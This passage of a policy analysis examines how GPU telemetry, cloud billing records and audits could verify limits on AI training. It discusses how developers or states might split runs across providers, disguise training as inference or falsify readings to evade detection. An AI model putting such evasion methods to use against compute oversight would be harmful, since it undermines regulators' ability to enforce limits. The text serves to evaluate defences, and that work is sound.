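| Finding runs split among providers | A tenant with several accounts | Fairly high if misses are scattered, near zero if one disguise fools every provider | A regulator that receives reports from all the providers |
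| Enforcing a limit between states | A government that controls the hardware | Less than 0.1% of all chip time | International inspectors |
| Auditing a company's disclosures | The company itself | A few percent of its computing | An independent auditor |

The tolerances are rough judgments. They depend mainly on what other evidence the investigator has and how little computing a violation requires.

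### Screening cloud customers

Cloud providers charge by the hour for each type of chip, and customers can't easily falsify the provider's billing records. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose using these records for compute accounting, which estimates how many operations a customer could have performed. They distinguish this from workload classification, which is meant to identify what kind of work the customer was doing.

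Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, that is enough for only about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 3% of the old US reporting threshold of 10^26. The provider can therefore rule out a reportable run on those chips that month without classifying any telemetry windows.

Classification becomes useful when a customer has rented enough hardware to break a rule. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider list the clusters large enough to train a leading model, record known workloads on them, and fit a classifier to the recordings. The provider would then verify the identity of each customer using such a cluster, ask what the customer planned to run, and compare the answer with the classifier's output. Staff would look more closely at cases where the classification was uncertain.

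Telemetry suits this role fairly well because the tenant can't tamper with the provider's readings, if the provider can collect them from outside the tenant's machine, and because the provider can ask questions before it accuses anyone. False alarms are probably a bigger problem than missed training. Heim and colleagues cite workload classifiers with about 95% accuracy and warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

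Some providers can't act as independent checks on AI developers. Google trains its models in its own data centers, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon, respectively. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. For monitoring purposes, these providers count as hardware operators, so someone else has to check their readings.

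### Adding up a split run

A customer could try to stay below a reporting threshold by dividing a training run among several accounts or providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect this, which requires providers to verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body.

Each provider first sorts jobs. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise, the provider compares three quantities with fixed thresholds: the total operations the rented hardware could perform, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and one that reaches one or two counts as "potentially training". For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for individual jobs, so that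 providers can still detect pieces of a larger run.

The central body then adds up the operations in each customer's suspicious jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran one after another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchanged enough data to belong to the same run. If a customer runs ten jobs of 10^25 operations each, the total reaches 10^26 and the body orders an inspection.

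It also requires one if the combined speed is high enough to reach the legal limit within about three years, which is roughly 10^18 operations per second, or 2,600 H100s at 40% of peak. Inspectors can therefore step in long before the total reaches the limit. An evader could stay below that speed, but reaching the limit would then take more than about three years. Seferis and Fist consider a delay that long "effectively safe" because the finished model would be far behind its competitors.

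Rahman and Tajdari argue that this defense fails if tenants can disguise training as other work. They would be right if providers used a telemetry classifier to clear jobs, but Seferis and Fist rely on much coarser measures. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the computing that training needs. Their argument is convincing for total operations, since making a job look like inference doesn't reduce the GPU-hours billed, but less convincing for bandwidth, because some training methods need much less communication.

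Such a coarse test would produce many false alarms. A company running a chatbot on 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak would reach 10^24 operations in 29 days. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider an unnecessary inspection better than a missed training run, and because few companies operate on that scale.

Telemetry could help the regulator decide which of these companies to inspect first. If the regulator missed a random 20% of a run's pieces, it would still count 80% of the computing and would catch any run at least 25% over the limit. But if it excluded from its count every job that looked like inference, one disguise that worked at every provider could hide the whole run.

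Seferis and Fist support their method with a step-by-step argument rather than a test on real or simulated jobs. They identify one case in which it would fail: a run whose parts barely communicate, for example because someone trains parts of the model separately and combines them at the end. The method also depends on identity checks that can link front companies to their real owner.

Another obstacle for the evader is finding enough providers. Heim and colleagues reason that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the legal limit is just above the largest existing run, an evader training the next generation would need to split the run among more than ten providers to keep each share below the limit, and few providers have that much capacity.

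### A limit between states

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much lower limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Countries would have to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. At the 8-bit precision and 50% efficiency the proposal assumes, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

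A large country could break the ban using a tiny share of its chip time. A training run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% of peak 16-bit throughput. A country with 100,000 H100s has 876 million GPU-hours a year, so one such run would use about 0.08% of them. If inspectors left 1% of that time unaccounted for, it would be enough for about a dozen runs.

Telemetry can't provide that level of certainty, and Scher and colleagues don't require it to. They list several other methods, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-running declared work. If the treaty's technical body still can't get enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. Under this rule, a monitor that everyone wrongly trusted would be more dangerous than one known to be unreliable,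 which would lead to idle chips rather than undetected training.

Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to require on-site inspectors at first. They estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring are two to five years away, with some further delay before new or modified chips are in use.

The limits may also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability drops threefold each year. At that rate, in three years a run of about 4 × 10^22 operations could produce what takes 10^24 today. They propose restricting AI research partly to slow this trend. Without such restrictions, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller jobs, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier does worst on disguises that run on a single GPU.

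### Auditing a company's use of computing

Other proposals would limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each leading company log all its workloads and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. In the blog version, they roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

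An independent auditor would check the company's figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this job into two parts: confirming how the company uses the computing that the auditor can see, and making sure the company has no other computing. Telemetry can help with the first part, but a chip that isn't connected to the monitor sends no readings.

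Even for the visible chips, the categories in the disclosure don't match the ones a training detector uses.

| Use in the company's log | What telemetry could check |
|---|---|
| Idle | Whether the chips are really doing little or nothing |
| Serving customers | Whether the work looks like inference, but not whether the requests came from customers or from the company's own staff |
| Capabilities research | Training runs, but not most of the inference done for research, such as generating training data |
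| Safety and other research | Whether the chips are training a model, but not what the research is for |

Telemetry would be most reliable for checking claims that chips are idle. Authentic power readings would immediately expose a company that hid research by reporting busy chips as spares or as new racks not yet in service. They could also reveal a training job logged as serving customers. But they would show nothing unusual if the company's own coding agents were improving its next model while running on the same kind of servers as its public chatbot.

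Someone has to look at the work itself to catch this kind of mislabeling. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. A sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project if such projects use 10% of that computing, but only a 45% chance if they use 2%. A reader would still have to recognize the mislabeled project from its description.

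Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total computing, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%. That error would be acceptable for showing a large shift in priorities, but not for enforcing an exact cap. The company usually controls its own machines, so telemetry would need the same hardware protection as it would under a treaty.

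### Whether the classifier can stay secret

White-box LoRA had the lowest detection rate of any disguise, at 42.6%, so it matters how often evaders will know how the classifier works. Rahman and Tajdari call an evader having this knowledge a "disaster scenario" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

The opposing view is that between states, a cheater would normally know how the classifier works. A government is unlikely to accept accusations based on a program it can't inspect, since a rival might have designed the program to produce false accusations or collect secrets. Both sides would therefore want to examine the classifier before signing a treaty.

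Rahman and Tajdari's description better fits cloud providers, whose tenants have no right to see the classifier. But even a tenant may not have to steal anything, because Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and the code for their workloads. A provider could gain some protection by training a similar classifier on its own private recordings. It is an open question how well a disguise developed against the public classifier would work against a private one.

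Between states, the argument for openness is strongest if an alarm leads directly to a penalty, and weaker if it only tells inspectors where to look, because they can then gather evidence that both sides can examine. Scher and colleagues describe a useful precedent in START I, a 1991 nuclear arms treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the telemetry from their missile tests, along with the playback equipment and format details needed to interpret it. States could similarly agree on how to collect and sign chip readings, then let each side analyze them with its own classifier.

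That would make a white-box attack harder, but treaty drafters should still plan for one, because intelligence agencies steal secrets and a state has the resources to build its own version of a rival's classifier. The 42.6% figure may also be too optimistic for a white-box attack, because the evader in that test knew only the previous version of the classifier.

A possible compromise is to publish the classifier but keep secret when the monitor takes measurements and which chips it checks, changing both for every audit. This would deter operators from training only when the monitor isn't taking measurements. It would do little against a disguise that runs all the time, since a randomly chosen stretch of disguised training is no easier to recognize than any other. It also wouldn't improve the coverage of a monitor that already reads every chip once a second.

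Secret sampling is more useful for checks that are impractical to do everywhere, such as re-running declared work or attaching current probes. If 5% of a site's declared jobs are false, re-running 60 random jobs gives about a 95% chance of including at least one false job. Even an operator that knows exactly how the checks work can't prepare for them, because it doesn't know what will be sampled.

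### Whether defenders have the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", especially when training uses several GPUs. They base this on the high detection rates for disguised multi-GPU training and on the resources the backward pass unavoidably uses.

Defenders can also keep the readings, an advantage Rahman and Tajdari don't discuss. At two bytes per number, the telemetry from 10,000 GPUs is only about 6 terabytes a year. A regulator that learned of a new disguise could run an improved classifier on old recordings, so an evader would have to fool future classifiers as well as the current one. This might deter a company that expects to be around in five years, but it would be less of a deterrent to a government that only needed to finish one model and copy it somewhere safe.

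Evaders also have the advantage of choosing the disguise, and they may need to succeed only once. Defenders need examples of each new disguise and have to keep false alarms low for everyone else. In Rahman and Tajdari's contest, the defenders could record each new disguise as soon as it appeared, but a regulator might not see its first example until after the training run had finished.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, is much more pessimistic about the related problem of governing AI at the inference stage, when people are using a finished model. Of the 20 methods Ansari rates, 15 already have some commercial technology behind them, but Ansari rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second rater checked seven of the 20 for technical readiness and agreed exactly on five.

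Ansari's finding doesn't directly contradict Rahman and Tajdari's, because the inference-stage methods concern how people use a model and which model answers them, while a training monitor is meant to detect changes to the weights. Ansari's companion study, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, covers detecting what chips are doing.

One reason for the pessimism does apply to telemetry, however. A state that runs its own models can subvert attestation and lie about which model is running, and a state that runs its own training can likewise try to falsify telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari avoid this problem by assuming that secure hardware keeps the readings genuine. Their claim that defenders have the advantage therefore applies to tenants now, but to states only if such hardware exists and withstands attack.

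### Telemetry among other kinds of evidence

Evidence from other sources could make up for some of telemetry's weaknesses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish on its own whether a country is complying.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Trustworthy records of what the chip did | Unsolved security problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
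| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use, combined with re-runs of declared work | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Staff may lie successfully |
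| National intelligence | Information from spying and surveillance | Other countries can't easily check it |

Rahman and Tajdari present their study as evidence for one of these layers, which they call built-in monitoring, but this overstates the connection. That layer of chip features would use secure boot and confidential computing to produce detailed records of a chip's work, far more than nine readings a second. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists workload classification among the less robust methods that could supplement the layers. Even the analog sensors in that paper are meant to help check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place, not whether a power trace looks like training.

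Combining kinds of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two monitors each miss 40% of training and their errors are independent, together they miss only 16%. But if both measure the chip's power draw, one from on the chip and one from outside it, a disguise that changes the true power draw may evade both, and the combined miss rate could stay near 40%. A whistleblower is a better backup for telemetry than a second power reading, because disguising the workload doesn't stop an engineer from reporting the training.

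Before Rahman and Tajdari ran their tests, Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that classifying chip activity from measurements such as power use is "likely difficult" when the evader is a well-resourced state. They thought it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labeled examples from the site itself. Rahman and Tajdari's results are encouraging for detecting weaker evaders, but they don't settle this doubt about states, because their evaders wrote no low-level code and the test assumed the readings were genuine.

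Scher and Thiergart found it more promising to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. They give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. A text token is about 4 bytes, so a connection of 0.4 megabytes a second is enough for 100,000 tokens a second. The gradients for a model with 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and sending them once over the same connection would take four days. The group could serve users but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run.

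This doesn't prevent training within the group. At 40% of peak, 128 H100s would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24. The method could enforce a limit like the old US threshold, but not the ban in Scher and colleagues' treaty. Training techniques that communicate hundreds of times less often would weaken the method further. Seferis and Fist cite two demonstrations, although only on models with up to a billion weights.

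### Training and forbidden training

Even a perfect training detector wouldn't show whether a run broke the rules. Suppose it correctly reports that 1,000 H100s spent 30 days training. At 40% of peak throughput, they performed about 10^24 operations, which is about the limit for a ban under Scher and colleagues' treaty, but at 10% they performed only a quarter of that. The nine readings can't reliably distinguish these cases, though readings of tensor-core activity would considerably narrow the range of possible totals.

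Telemetry from individual chips also doesn't show which of them worked on the same model, so they might have trained one large model or 50 small ones. Fifty equal runs would each take about 2 × 10^22 operations, which the treaty would allow with approval. Records of network traffic between servers would help, as would the operator's job logs if someone could verify them.

Some rules also depend on what a model is for or what data it is trained on. The treaty would permit specialized systems, such as those for self-driving cars, and Executive Order 14110 had separate reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Training a model on proteins could produce very similar telemetry to training one on English text. Heim and colleagues write that providers can't currently verify such details without looking at a customer's code or data, though confidential computing might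 eventually let customers prove them without revealing anything else.

The amount of training is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Ansari points out that developers can improve a model's performance by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times. A capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more compute for inference. A monitor could therefore correctly identify whether each chip was used for training and still misjudge how capable the resulting system was.

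### The law in late 2026

No major law in force requires anyone to monitor GPU telemetry for training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places the resulting duties on the developer. Ansari lists this threshold as in force, the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110 as revoked, and the UK's code of practice as still emerging and without statutory force. None of the three limits inference. NVIDIA plans to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds, but this is a company policy intended to counter smuggling, not to regulate training.

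Interest in slowing AI development has grown, though. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first add compute disclosures to the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, then move to a channel with real liability for false statements.

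A bill introduced in California in early December 2026 would go further. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cap, from April 2027, the share of computing that the largest developers can use for frontier AI research and development. The cap would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. The analysis comes from supporters of the bill who have advised one of its co-sponsors.

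The bill's cap covers training, experiments and running AI agents. Agents run on inference, so a monitor that counted only training would underestimate the total. The bill would also make developers wait a set period after a model's weights last changed before using it to automate their own research. Telemetry could help show when a training run ended, but the auditor would need other evidence to tell which model the company's agents used afterward.
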